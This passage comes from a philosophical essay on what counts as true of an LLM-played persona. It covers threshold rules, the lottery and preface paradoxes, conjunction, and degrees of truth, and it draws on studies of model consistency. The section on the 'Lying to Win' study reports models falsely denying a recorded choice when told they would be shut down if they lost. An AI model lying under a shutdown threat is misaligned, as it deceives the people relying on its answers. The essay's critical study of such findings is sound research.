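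An overall score can mislead by hiding variation that scoring each sentence would reveal. In one of the paper's examples, two essays by someone "neither extrovert nor introvert" both come out neutral on average, but one is even-tempered throughout while the other swings between wanting company and wanting to be alone.

The accuracy score is still an average over sentences, so it doesn't give the share of responses that stay in character throughout. GPT-4o's essays had about 12 sentences that could be scored. At an accuracy of 0.93, the bounds allow between 16 and 93 per cent of 12-sentence essays to be free of slips, and the figure would be 42 per cent if slips were independent. Shin and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and length, but a longer essay has more sentences that could contain a slip. Each test also covers a single trait, so the results can't show whether a model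 that slips on one trait tends to slip on others too.

### Single answers and whole respondents

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents have studied how answers to different questions are related, since they can compare the simulated answers with real people's. Their probabilities are mostly shares of a population rather than of one persona's profiles, but the same bounds apply.

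Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, use an example about debt from an American survey. Given the share of people with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan, anywhere from 0 to 40.6 per cent could have both. In the survey, 28.0 per cent did. Jev, a commercial prediction model, predicted 16.1 per cent when it generated one answer and used it to predict the next. Even so, this method fit the combinations of answers slightly better overall than predicting the two debts separately. The study covers one version of one model and a small selection of two-option questions.

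A model can be accurate on every question and still get combinations of answers badly wrong. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained a model on one survey question at a time and tested it on teachers from countries not in its training data. The error, measured by a divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.012 for single questions but 0.150 for combinations of related answers. They then trained a second model to produce complete questionnaires, and weighted these so that the totals for each question matched the first model's predictions. The error on single questions stayed at 0.012, while the error on combinations fell to 0.013.

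Models that answer a whole questionnaire in character can give answers that are too closely related, unlike the model trained on single questions, whose answers were too weakly related. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. Among the simulated employees, 67 per cent of the pairs of scales meant to measure different things were too closely related to pass a standard test of distinctness, compared with 33 per cent among the real employees. The best model scored 0.81 for overall resemblance to the human data, while a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar finding by Shi and Haupt, whose simulated philosophers'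 answers were too strongly correlated across questions.

Improving a model's answers to single questions may not improve the correlations between them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey like a member of a given group. Training on text by members of the group matched the answers to single questions better, but telling the model whom to play matched the correlations between questions slightly better. Neither method came close to the human correlations. These correlations are between the average answers of ten groups, so they are weaker evidence about how traits combine within one persona.

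Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest, but have not tested, that a model reduces a detailed profile to a single direction such as "hardworking" and answers everything accordingly. If the model that plays Mara does something similar, her patience, her calm and her dislike of fuss will tend to be present or absent together, and a description made up of such traits could be far more probable than if they were independent. That would not help much with a list that also includes her left-handedness and her black tea, because neither has much to do with her temperament or with the other.

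## When answers are taken one question at a time

The lottery and preface arguments use profile probabilities. Answer probabilities, which come from separate conversations, cause a further problem. A user could ask Mara whether she was born on 1 January, then in a new conversation whether she was born on 2 January, and so on through the year. The 365 probabilities of a "yes" need not add up to 1. If they don't, no set of weights on profiles could have produced them, and conjunctions can then fail even at thresholds where the lottery argument does not apply.

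### The number-guessing game

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test with numbers in place of birthdays. The user's first message is "Think of an integer between 1 and n, but don't say it to me." A fixed reply confirms that the model has thought of one. The user then asks whether the number is 1. In separate trials with the same opening, the user asks whether it is 2, or 3, and so on up to n.

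If the model really had chosen a number, the probabilities of a "yes" would have to add up to 1. Suppose it chooses a number x before it receives the question, so that the choice doesn't depend on what the user asks, and then answers honestly. It says yes to "Is it 7?" in exactly those trials in which x is 7. The probability of a yes to each number i is therefore P(x = i), and

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to n) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = n) = 1.

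A model needn't pick every number equally often. If it picks 7 in 60 per cent of trials, it will say yes to 7 in 60 per cent of them, and the rates at which it says yes to each of the other numbers will add up to 40 per cent.

With n = 10, the researchers asked 17 models each of the ten questions 200 times at a temperature of 1 and added up the frequencies of "yes" answers.

| Model | Sum over ten numbers |
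|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o (May and November 2024 versions), GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 0 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

(The paper also gives o1-mini a sum of −0.005, which must be a mistake, because frequencies can't be negative.)

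A sum of 0 means that the model said no in all 2,000 trials. If a "no" counts as affirming that the number isn't the one in the question, all ten denials have an answer probability of 1, estimated from 200 trials each. Together they contradict the statement, already in the conversation, that the model has thought of a number between 1 and 10. For profile probabilities, raising the threshold t to 1 blocked the contradiction, though it left few truths about Mara. Here every denial is true even at t = 1, so the contradiction remains.

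No single distribution over the ten numbers could give this result. The probabilities of the ten denials would add up to 9 (as those of the birthday denials add up to 364), so they couldn't all be above 0.9. Ten options are therefore too few for a lottery case at a threshold of 0.95. The seven models at the top of the table produce one anyway, because the probabilities they give the denials add up to 10.

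Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer "no" to each question because a guess at a number between 1 and 10 is usually wrong, which makes "no" the more likely answer. On this account, the model turns a claim with a probability of 0.9 into an answer it gives every time. It rounds up each denial separately, without comparing it with the others.

Sums above 1 cause a different problem. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 2.18 when the user offered only three numbers. No answer can have a probability above 1, so the two less probable answers add up to at least 1.18, and one of them must have at least 0.59. Two incompatible claims, such as that the number is 1 and that it is 2, are then both more probable than not. One merit of the threshold rule was that two incompatible claims couldn't both pass with t above one half. With answer probabilities and a threshold of 0.55, both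 would be true of the persona, and conjunction closure would give a contradiction from these two claims alone.

The same version had a sum of 0 for two numbers, 1.6 for five, 2.025 for nine and 0.08 for twenty. Its sum for ten was 1.085, and the difference from 1 could be sampling error, since the standard error is about 0.06, but the other sums make it doubtful that the model had chosen a number. A sum near 1 is also weak evidence of a hidden choice. A model that says yes only to 7 has a sum of exactly 1, and so does a model that says yes to every question at random one time in ten. At a temperature of 0.1, this version of GPT-4o came close to the first pattern, saying yes to 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials, with a sum of 0.985.

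A sum far from 1 proves that the answers don't come from one distribution, so they can't serve as a basis for the threshold rule. The model may still have chosen a number and lied about it.

### Looking for the hidden choice

A more direct test is to ask the model what it chose. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model secretly choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, while another model asked it yes-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model for the index of its chosen item in the copy, to avoid disturbing the main game. GPT-4o's reply changed on 43 per cent of turns in the number game and 23 per cent in the game with named things. With every model, the reply changed at least once in almost every game. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the software allowed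 it, so random sampling explains few of these changes.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden goals drift, and they consider this a serious obstacle to convincing personas. They also found that training could reduce the changes. When they penalised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for moving away from its first probe, the share of turns with a change fell from 37 to 14 per cent.

Another reading is that the model had no goal that could drift. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the probe adds text to the conversation, so the reply shows what the model favours after the probe, not what it had chosen before. In a standard model, the tokens so far determine the internal state. Suppose a user tells the model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reaches "DONE" has the same text and therefore the same state.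 If the model later names 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference must have arisen when the software sampled the answer.

This partly answers the question raised by the game of twenty questions, whether a model can hold a choice that appears nowhere in the context. A model could hold the same choice in every run, for example if it always favoured 7. But if it held 7 in one run and 3 in another, the sampled text would have to differ between the runs, even if only in the wording of an acknowledgement.

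Shkolnikov tested the argument on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, by telling them to choose secretly from ten numbered options. When nothing in the context recorded a choice, their later answers were spread across the ten options. When the instructions added "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability went to option 8. In a third version, he sampled an option and put it into the conversation. The models then preferred that option in about 99 per cent of the branches.

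When the context recorded no choice, the model's replies also changed from probe to probe, much as Luo and colleagues had reported. Recording a choice reduced the rate of change to almost zero. Some change is expected even from a perfectly consistent player. If the model would have named 34 and then tells the guesser that its number is odd, it has to name a different number at the next probe.

The study is a preprint by a single author and covers two models of similar size. He preregistered this experiment, and a later correction to one set of prompts didn't change the main result. The argument about identical text doesn't depend on the experiment, and it applies to newer and larger models that work the same way.

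A number trick in the study by Huang and colleagues provides similar evidence. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, then to duplicate, move and remove some of them in a fixed routine. If the model carries out the steps correctly, the last remaining number always equals one that it set aside earlier. When models had to answer directly, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, got this right in 39 of 150 trials, and no other model got more than 20. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, got all 150 right, and o3-mini got 145. The researchers attribute this to the written reasoning, which puts the numbers into the text that the model works from. However, reasoning before answering doesn't always lead to a high score, as o4-mini also does this and got only 54 right.

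### Consistency within one conversation

In the number-guessing game, asking each question in a separate trial keeps the model from taking its earlier answers into account. When all the questions come in one conversation, the model can make each answer fit the earlier ones, even if it never chose a number.

Models are fairly good at keeping their answers consistent in short games. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), models chose a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 and answered up to 20 questions about it. Some questions were traps, whose correct answers followed from earlier ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed logically consistent in 95.5 per cent of games, the cheaper Flash in 91.2 per cent and the cheapest, Flash-Lite, in 82.5 per cent.

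Huang and colleagues got much worse results from a longer and harder game. The model is told to think of an object, then answers up to 250 questions comparing it with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The model fails once no object on the researchers' list of 60 fits all its answers. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o failed 173 of 200, after an average of 75.

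The researchers' own follow-up suggests that the lack of a hidden choice accounts for only a small part of the failures, although they regard it as the main cause. Telling GPT-4o its object at every step raised the share of games without a contradiction from 13.5 to 21 per cent, and adding the correct rankings of the objects raised it to 27.5 per cent. The model still contradicted itself in almost three-quarters of the games, even though it no longer had anything to remember. Badola and colleagues' models had fewer chances to make mistakes because the games were shorter, and fewer difficult comparisons to make because the prompt listed the attributes of every word.

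In the comparison game, a single conversation contradicts itself, so it doesn't give a profile of anyone. In the number-guessing game, each conversation is consistent, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them.

### Denying a choice on the record

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of three to five objects and write its name in a marked field of every reply, along with some reasoning and a yes or no. After a few questions that fit all the objects, the researchers copied the whole conversation once for each object and asked each copy about a different one. In the fruit game, they asked one copy whether the object was the apple, another whether it was the banana, and so on.

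The researchers counted a game as deceptive if the model said no in every copy. With no stakes, none of the three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3-235B) ever did this. In the number-guessing game, two of the three GPT-4o versions had denied every option in every trial. The two games differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if writing the choice down keeps the separate answers consistent. The count doesn't register a model that says yes in two copies, so a rate of zero doesn't show that the answers were fully consistent.

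The researchers then told the models that they would lose the game if they answered yes to one of these questions, and that a loser would be "immediately terminated and shut down". GPT-4o still never denied every object, but Gemini denied every object in 26.72 per cent of games and Qwen in 42 per cent. The threat of losing alone had almost no effect, with rates of at most 1.28 per cent.

Marioriyad and colleagues interpret these denials as deception brought on by the threat. The case for this is stronger than it would be for the number-guessing game because there was a recorded object to lie about, and because the temperature was 0, so the increase must come from the threat rather than a random draw. But the measure counts only the "no" answers and doesn't check whether the model wrote down the same object in each copy. Suppose Qwen had written "apple" throughout and was then asked about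 the apple. It could have kept "apple" in the field and falsely said no, or it could have switched to "banana" and truthfully said no, breaking the rule to keep the object fixed.

It is also unclear whose goal the denials served. Shkolnikov warns against treating a goal supplied by the prompt as one the model has independently. The prompt here describes a game in which the model loses by answering yes, so a denial could be a move in the game, like a bluff in poker. For truth about personas, this matters less than the fact that a recorded choice can fail to control later answers when the context gives the model a reason to say something else.

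### Stated probabilities and sure losses

Instead of counting yeses, a user could ask the model how probable a claim is. Such answers have often been incoherent as well. In January 2024 Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both together, of either, and of one without the other. By the probability axioms, certain combinations of these answers must come to zero, for example

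P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers deviated from zero in a regular pattern. Combinations with as many plus signs as minus signs were close to zero. Those with one more plus than minus, like the one above, were too high, and those with two more were higher still. People's errors follow the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths explain it by a bias towards the middle of the scale, which raises each small probability slightly and cancels only when there are equal numbers of plus and minus signs. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

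Philosophers often press the case for coherence with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, although the person who accepts them considers each one fair. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, constructs one for language models. Let A and B be two claims that can't both be true. The model spreads its weight over three hypotheses about how probable they are:

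| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer. Asked for the probability of A in one conversation, it says 30 per cent, since that answer has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. Asked for the probability of B in another, it says 40 per cent. But for "A or B" it says 30 per cent, because the second and third hypotheses both give that answer and their combined weight is 0.6. The model has put the probability of "A or B" below that of B alone.

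A bookmaker can exploit these answers with bets that pay 100 dollars. The model buys a bet on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for 30, which leaves it 40 dollars down. If A or B turns out true, it collects 100 dollars on one bet and pays 100 on another. If neither is true, nobody pays anything. The model loses 40 dollars either way. Goldstein uses a similar construction to produce a model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and would pay a small fee for each exchange around the cycle.

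The failure here differs from that of the number-guessing game. All the weights in Goldstein's example come from one coherent distribution, and the failure arises when the model reports only the most probable answer. In his simpler example, A and B each have a probability of 0.4, and the model answers no to A, no to B, and yes to "A or B", which has a probability of 0.8. Each denial has a probability of 0.6, so under the threshold rule this is a small lottery case for any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. The Dutch book would disappear if the bookmaker had to use the weighted average of the model's answers. The prices would then be 21 dollars for A, 25 for B and 46 for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two.

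Goldstein's argument needs two conditions that the title of his paper doesn't suggest. No hypothesis may have a weight of one half or more, and the less probable hypotheses must agree about "A or B" while disagreeing about A and about B. Goldstein thinks models will generally be uncertain enough for such cases to arise. He also concedes that his results mainly concern questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account, so he allows that there may be a coherent agent that lasts only as long as the conversation.

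More recent work gives some reason to expect better coherence on ordinary factual matters. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) finds that larger models pass consistency checks on their stated beliefs more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from its responses to different prompts, and concludes that, at least in the settings tested, "belief" helps to predict what highly capable models do. But models are trained to put the Eiffel Tower in Paris in every conversation, not to settle on a birthday for Mara. The newest models in the number-guessing study date from April 2025, so its exact sums may not hold for current ones. Larger models' better record on facts doesn't show that the sums have improved, since in that study Llama 3.1 8B came closer to 1 than the 70-billion-parameter version.

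### Complete profiles and recorded answers

Sampling complete profiles removes the failures that come from combining separate conversations. If the model has to write down its number in every run, the frequencies of the ten numbers add up to 1. Two incompatible claims can't both have frequencies above one half, and a threshold of 1 again prevents the contradiction. The combinations that Zhu and Griffiths tested equal zero when every probability in them is a share of the same set of profiles, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from bets priced at those probabilities.

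The lottery and preface arguments remain, because they never depended on separate conversations. Goldstein's two denials also still pass any threshold up to 0.6.

Complete profiles also raise a difficulty of their own, because the way of asking can affect the weights. A questionnaire could ask for Mara's birthday directly or go through the calendar with yes-no questions. Both methods give her exactly one birthday in every consistent run. But suppose the model answers no to each date for as long as its earlier answers allow, as the zeros in the number-guessing game suggest it might. Mara is then born on 31 December in every profile if the questions run forwards through the year, and on 1 January if they run backwards. Both distributions are coherent, but they put all their weight on different birthdays. A supporter of the threshold rule therefore has to specify the questionnaire as well as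 the model and the temperature.

Discarding the inconsistent runs can shift the weights too. In a questionnaire as demanding as the comparison game, this would remove more than four-fifths of GPT-4o's runs. If some objects produce inconsistent answers more often than others, the remaining runs will underrepresent those objects.

Recording an answer in the conversation has a narrower effect than using complete profiles, but it removes one of the failures they leave in place. Once Mara has said that she was born on 9 March, that date should have a probability close to 1, judging by Shkolnikov's results. The denial of that date is then no longer true of her, and the other 364 denials are consistent with it, so the lottery case about her birthday disappears without a change to the threshold. Asking questions separately also becomes safer, provided that each one goes to a copy of the conversation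 that contains the date, rather than to a fresh conversation with only her four lines.

Recording a persona's birthday does little to settle her telephone number. Recording also doesn't remove the preface case, because small chances of error still add up over a long list of recorded facts. If the context gives the model a reason to deny what it has recorded, as the threat of shutdown may have done for Qwen, a rule based on the model's answers can count the denial as true even though the conversation still contains the original choice.

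## Giving up conjunction

Even with complete profiles and recorded answers, the threshold rule has trouble with Mara's telephone number, which nobody has asked for, and with her list of 100 traits. One response is to keep the rule and give up conjunction closure. Each of the 100 traits is then true of Mara, although the description as a whole is not. Likewise, for each day of the year, it is true that she wasn't born on that day, but it is not true that she was born on none of them. The birthday derivation therefore stops at the step that joins the denials.

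Kyburg took this position about belief. In his 1970 paper with the pun on conjunctivitis, he asked whether an idealised body of scientific knowledge that contains two statements must also contain their conjunction. He argued that it need not, though he found the opposite answer tempting. He returned to the question in *The Rule of Adjunction and Reasonable Inference* (1997). Adjunction is the step from two statements, P and Q, to the single statement "P and Q". According to Makinson, this step is sound in deduction but not in uncertain reasoning.

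Foley gave up the conjunction rule to keep the Lockean thesis. He held that a person can rationally have beliefs she knows to be jointly inconsistent, since avoiding this could mean giving up many well-supported beliefs because of one error she can't locate. One worry is that people could then dismiss any proof that their beliefs conflict. Foley answered, roughly, that such a proof has force when the conflicting beliefs are few and loses force as their number grows.

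### What reasoning survives

Under profile probabilities, the threshold rule keeps its other logical merits without conjunction closure. Anything that follows from a single truth about Mara is also true of her, so a true conjunction has true conjuncts, and a claim and its negation are never both true. In classical logic anything follows from inconsistent premises, but deriving an arbitrary conclusion from the birthday denials would require using all of them together. As Makinson points out, someone who never conjoins beliefs avoids this risk but misses many useful conclusions.

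It is safe to conjoin a truth with a claim that holds in every profile, because this doesn't lower its probability. So it is true of Mara that she has a birthday and that it isn't 9 March. Makinson includes a rule of this kind in a set of six that James Hawthorne proposed for reasoning with a probability threshold. Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that the six would yield every sound rule with finitely many premises, but Paris and Simmonds found sound rules that they don't yield. For example, suppose that Mara kept a light in Orkney, Shetland or Skye, and that some claim about her reaches the threshold among the profiles set in Orkney or Shetland, among those set in Shetland or Skye, and among those set in Orkney or Skye. The claim must then reach the threshold among all the profiles, which we can prove by adding up the weights but not by using the six rules.

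Small groups of truths can always hold together. By the lower bound on conjunctions, the profiles that fit all of n truths have a total weight of at least 1 − n(1 − t). This is above zero, so that the n truths can hold together, if

t > 1 − 1/n.

At a threshold of 0.99, any 99 truths can all hold together, but 100 truths may not. Suppose every pair of digits is equally likely to end Mara's telephone number. For each of the 100 pairs, the statement that her number does not end in that pair has probability 0.99 and so counts as true, but the 100 statements cannot all hold. The guarantee is weaker than conjunction closure, since truths that can hold together may still have a conjunction whose probability is below the threshold.

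Foley's answer therefore has an exact counterpart for personas. At a threshold of 0.99, if someone proves that five claims about Mara conflict, at least one of them is not true of her. The same doesn't follow from a proof that 365 claims conflict.

The bound also lets us infer limits on the threshold from the claims that pass it. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, follow Foley and use versions of the two paradoxes to work out how a person's beliefs relate to her degrees of confidence. Suppose someone has a list of everything that is true of Mara but doesn't know the threshold, t. If 100 claims on the list cannot all hold, t is at most 0.99. If the list contains n traits and the claim that at least one of them is wrong, those n + 1 claims conflict, so t is at most n/(n + 1). An omission from the list can give a lower limit. If 20 cottages are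 equally likely to be Mara's and the list doesn't rule out any of them, t must be above 0.95.

The smallest number of a person's beliefs that can conflict reflects how cautious she is, but for Mara's truths that number depends on t, which somebody chose. Lowering t from 0.99 to 0.9 would add truths about her, but as few as ten of them could then conflict. Makinson finds it reasonable to live with inconsistent beliefs about a million lottery tickets, but thinks the example would be less convincing with a dozen or even a hundred. He suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when it arises only from a large number of beliefs and removing it would take a lot of work, as it would for an author who had to recheck every source in a book. Whether Mara's truths meet the first condition depends on the choice of t. The second condition has no obvious counterpart in her case, because there are no sources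 to recheck.

### Truth without conjunction closure

Kyburg and Foley gave up conjunction closure for belief, but others have given it up for something closer to truth. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a logic for discussions whose participants disagree or use words in slightly different senses. In this discussive logic, a statement counts as asserted in the discussion if at least one participant holds it. If one participant says that the harbour is safe and another says that it isn't, the discussion contains both statements but not their conjunction, because nobody holds that the harbour is both safe and not safe.

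Dominic Hyde defended a similar account of vague words, called subvaluationism, in 1997. It counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one acceptable way of drawing the line. If Fred is borderline bald, "Fred is bald" and "Fred is not bald" are both true, but "Fred is bald and not bald" is not, because it is false wherever one draws the line.

Lewis's treatment of Watson's wound follows the same pattern, since a claim need only be true in one consistent fragment of the story. Lewis had earlier suggested that it must be true in every fragment. He came to favour requiring only one, though he didn't think anyone had to choose between the two methods once and for all.

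All three accounts require only one participant, line or fragment, while the threshold rule requires a large share of the profiles. This makes a difference to the logic:

| A claim is true if it holds in | Can a claim and its negation both be true? | Is a conjunction of truths always true? | Does a true disjunction always have a true disjunct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one case | Yes | No | Yes |
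| A share of at least t | No | No | No |
| Every case | No | Yes | No |

Hyde could defend subvaluationism by comparing it with supervaluationism, the better-known view that a sentence is true if it is true wherever one draws the line. On that view, "Fred is bald or not bald" is true although neither half is. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to object to an untrue conjunction of two truths. The comparison helps the threshold rule less, because that rule has both oddities. Its advantage over subvaluationism is that it never makes a claim and its negation both true.

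### What "and" adds

The main objection to giving up conjunction closure concerns the meaning of "and". Someone who says "Mara is patient" and then "Mara is dry" seems to have said the same thing as someone who says "Mara is patient and dry", so it is hard to see how the two shorter sentences could be true and the longer one not true. Makinson quotes a 1929 note in which Frank Ramsey remarks that it is self-contradictory to assert a series of statements and also assert that one of them is false.

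Ramsey adds that one can still be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each". The supporter's reply relies on the same difference between asserting something and calling it probable. "It is true of Mara that" is an operator, a phrase that turns one statement into another, and it works like "it is likely that". For each number on a die, it is likely that a roll won't land on that number, but the roll is certain to land on one of the six. This shows that joining two statements of likelihood is different from stating the likelihood of a conjunction, not that "and" has an unusual meaning.

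In the same way, the supporter can accept that it is true of Mara that she is patient and true of Mara that she is dry, with "and" in its ordinary sense. The supporter denies only that it must then be true of Mara that she is patient and dry. Littlejohn defends inconsistent beliefs only for "at least one important notion of belief". The supporter might likewise claim only that high probability gives one useful notion of truth about a persona, leaving room for others.

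### Reading the truths aloud

To test this reply, suppose an actor reads out the studio's list of Mara's 100 traits: "Mara is left-handed. She distrusts weather forecasts. She takes her tea black." If the audience is meant to understand "it is likely that" before each sentence, they are hearing 100 separate forecasts and should not imagine a woman who has all 100 traits. A weather presenter can give forecasts for 100 towns in this way, and few viewers will expect all of them to be right. But if "it is true of Mara that" applies once to the whole reading, it applies to a conjunction with a probability of 0.048, and the reading is not true of her.

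People normally read a character description in the second way, as an account of one woman, and the grammar often requires this reading. Suppose the list continues, "She has a cat. It sleeps in an old boot." The word "it" refers to the cat in the first sentence, so the second sentence can't be assessed separately. The studio could write "She has a cat that sleeps in an old boot" instead, but that already combines the two claims.

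A supporter might borrow the conjunction Jaśkowski introduced in 1949, which can be read as "A and, as somebody in the discussion holds, B". Adjunction is valid for this conjunction. The version for personas would be "Mara is left-handed and, it is also true of her, she takes her tea black". This is true whenever both traits reach the threshold, because the second part means only that its trait has reached it. The operator reply is therefore consistent, and the actor could truthfully read the whole list. But the claims together would not describe one person, since the audience would still not know whether any version of Mara has all the traits.

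The difference matters in practice if a developer copies every claim that reaches the threshold into a new prompt for Mara. The prompt presents the claims together, without their probabilities. If Shkolnikov's results for recorded choices carry over, each of the 100 traits will then have a probability close to 1. The full description may well become true of the new Mara, although fewer than one in twenty of the old profiles fitted it. Makinson discusses a similar policy of treating a conclusion as certain once it has passed the threshold. He calls this policy "quick and dirty", and it has had some appeal among computer scientists working on artificial intelligence. He objects that it can bring back the lottery paradox. That would happen here if the developer also copied the birthday denials, because the prompt would then rule out every day of the year as Mara's birthday.

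### Fragments and samples

Readers can describe inconsistent stories without hedging every sentence because they can tell from the text where the consistent fragments are. The two accounts of Watson's wound, for example, are in different passages. Lewis believed that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through, and he suggested that the book without its final chapters might be a consistent fragment. A reader who notices that two truths in a story conflict can point to the passages they come from, and can safely combine truths from the same fragment.

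The obvious counterpart of a fragment is a profile, since every profile is consistent. If a claim only had to hold in one profile to be true of Mara, it would be true that she was born on 9 March, true that she was born on 2 November, and true that she spent her career on a windless lake. Lewis's method gives sensible results for a story that is consistent apart from a few slips because its fragments agree about nearly everything else, whereas Mara's profiles disagree about nearly everything her four lines leave open.

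Profiles also don't help to explain why some of the threshold rule's truths can't be combined. At a threshold of 0.99, any three birthday denials can be combined but no four can, so the denials don't divide into groups, unlike the passages about Watson.

Groups of similar profiles would be closer to what Lewis had in mind. Suppose Mara is a widow who misses company in 60 per cent of her profiles, and in the rest she never married and likes to be alone, with many smaller details varying to match. These two versions would be a little like the parts of Asimov's novel. However, real profiles may not divide so neatly, and a researcher would have to decide how similar they must be to count as one version. Her birthday could also be spread over the whole year within each group, which would produce a lottery case in both.

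Lewis's method better fits contradictions within a single transcript. In a long conversation, Mara might say that she was born in March and much later that she was born in November, as GPT-4o contradicted itself when it compared objects. Each claim is true in its own part of the conversation, but it is not true that she was born in both months. The birthday denials are different because they conflict before Mara has said anything about her birthday, so there are no passages on the subject to separate.

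## Degrees of truth

If we give up conjunction but keep the threshold, each of Mara's 365 birthday denials still counts as simply true. Another response is to reject the threshold, because it treats a claim with a probability of 0.997 as true and ignores the remaining 0.003.

On this view, a claim about a persona is true to a degree between 0 and 1, which measures how true the claim is rather than how confident anyone is in it. The claim that Mara was not born on 9 March is true to degree 0.997, so the derivation can't start from the premise that it is true without qualification. Supporters of the view also don't need to defend one value of t against another. But they do need a rule for conjunctions, and the obvious rules don't work.

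### Minimum, product and sum

In classical logic, the truth values of A and B settle the truth value of "A and B". In many degree theories, the degrees of truth of A and B likewise settle the degree of "A and B". As Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, the usual rule gives a conjunction the lowest degree among its parts, and some theories multiply the degrees instead. A third rule, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds up the degrees of the n parts and subtracts n − 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative.

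The birthday denials provide one test. No profile fits all 365 of them, so their conjunction should have degree 0. Another test uses three wordings of one claim: "Mara owns a boat", "Mara has a boat of her own", and "there is a boat that belongs to Mara". If each is true to degree 0.8, their conjunction should be too, since repeating a claim doesn't make it less true.

| Rule | 365 birthday denials | Three wordings of one claim |
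|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.997 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.367 | 0.512 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correct degree | 0 | 0.8 |

The minimum rule does especially badly with Mara's birthday, because it makes the claim that she was born on no day of the year almost entirely true. Theories that use the minimum for "and" usually use the maximum for "or", so the claim that she was born on 1 January, or 2 January, or any other day of the year gets a degree of only 0.003.

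No formula can give the right degree for every conjunction from the degrees of its parts alone. Suppose someone words the claim that Mara was not born on 1 January in 365 different ways. Each version has degree 364/365, and so should their conjunction. The 365 claims that each deny a different birthday also have degree 364/365, but their conjunction should have degree 0, because it rules out every day of the year. The degrees of the parts are the same in both cases, so the formula would give both conjunctions the same degree, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

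Kamp's *Two Theories about Adjectives* (1975) makes a similar argument with one claim and its negation. Suppose "Mara has a cat" is true to degree 0.5, so its negation is too. Then "Mara has a cat and Mara has a cat" should be true to degree 0.5, and "Mara has a cat and Mara has no cat" to degree 0, even though the parts of both conjunctions are true to degree 0.5.

None of the three rules is correct for every conjunction, because each fits only one kind of connection between claims. Minimum works for rewordings, product works for independent traits, and Łukasiewicz's rule works when no two claims can be false together, as with the birthday denials. Minimum gives the upper bound on the probability of a conjunction, and Łukasiewicz's rule gives the lower bound.

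### Pink, red and small

The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem for theories of vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither clearly true nor clearly false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false because the two colours exclude each other. If the blob is also a borderline case of smallness, "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. So a conjunction of two borderline claims can be either false or borderline, depending on what the claims are about.

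Fine calls such logical relations between borderline claims "penumbral connections". Where someone draws the line for "red" affects where they can draw the line for "pink", but not where they can draw it for "small". He argues mainly against theories with a third truth value, "indefinite", and extends the argument to theories with degrees of truth. He compares the error to working out whether a compound claim is possible from whether each part is necessary, impossible or contingent. This doesn't work because the conjunction of two contingent claims can be either possible or impossible.

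Someone who likes the minimum rule could reply that contradictions about borderline cases don't sound entirely false. People do say that a man like Fred, who is borderline bald, is and isn't bald. Even if this reply works for Fred, it doesn't carry over to Mara's cat. In every profile she either has a cat or doesn't, never both, so nothing could make the contradiction partly true.

Fine's own solution is supervaluationism, which doesn't use degrees. Its counterpart for personas is the unanimity rule, which leaves very few truths about Mara.

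### A defence of minimum from the law of evidence

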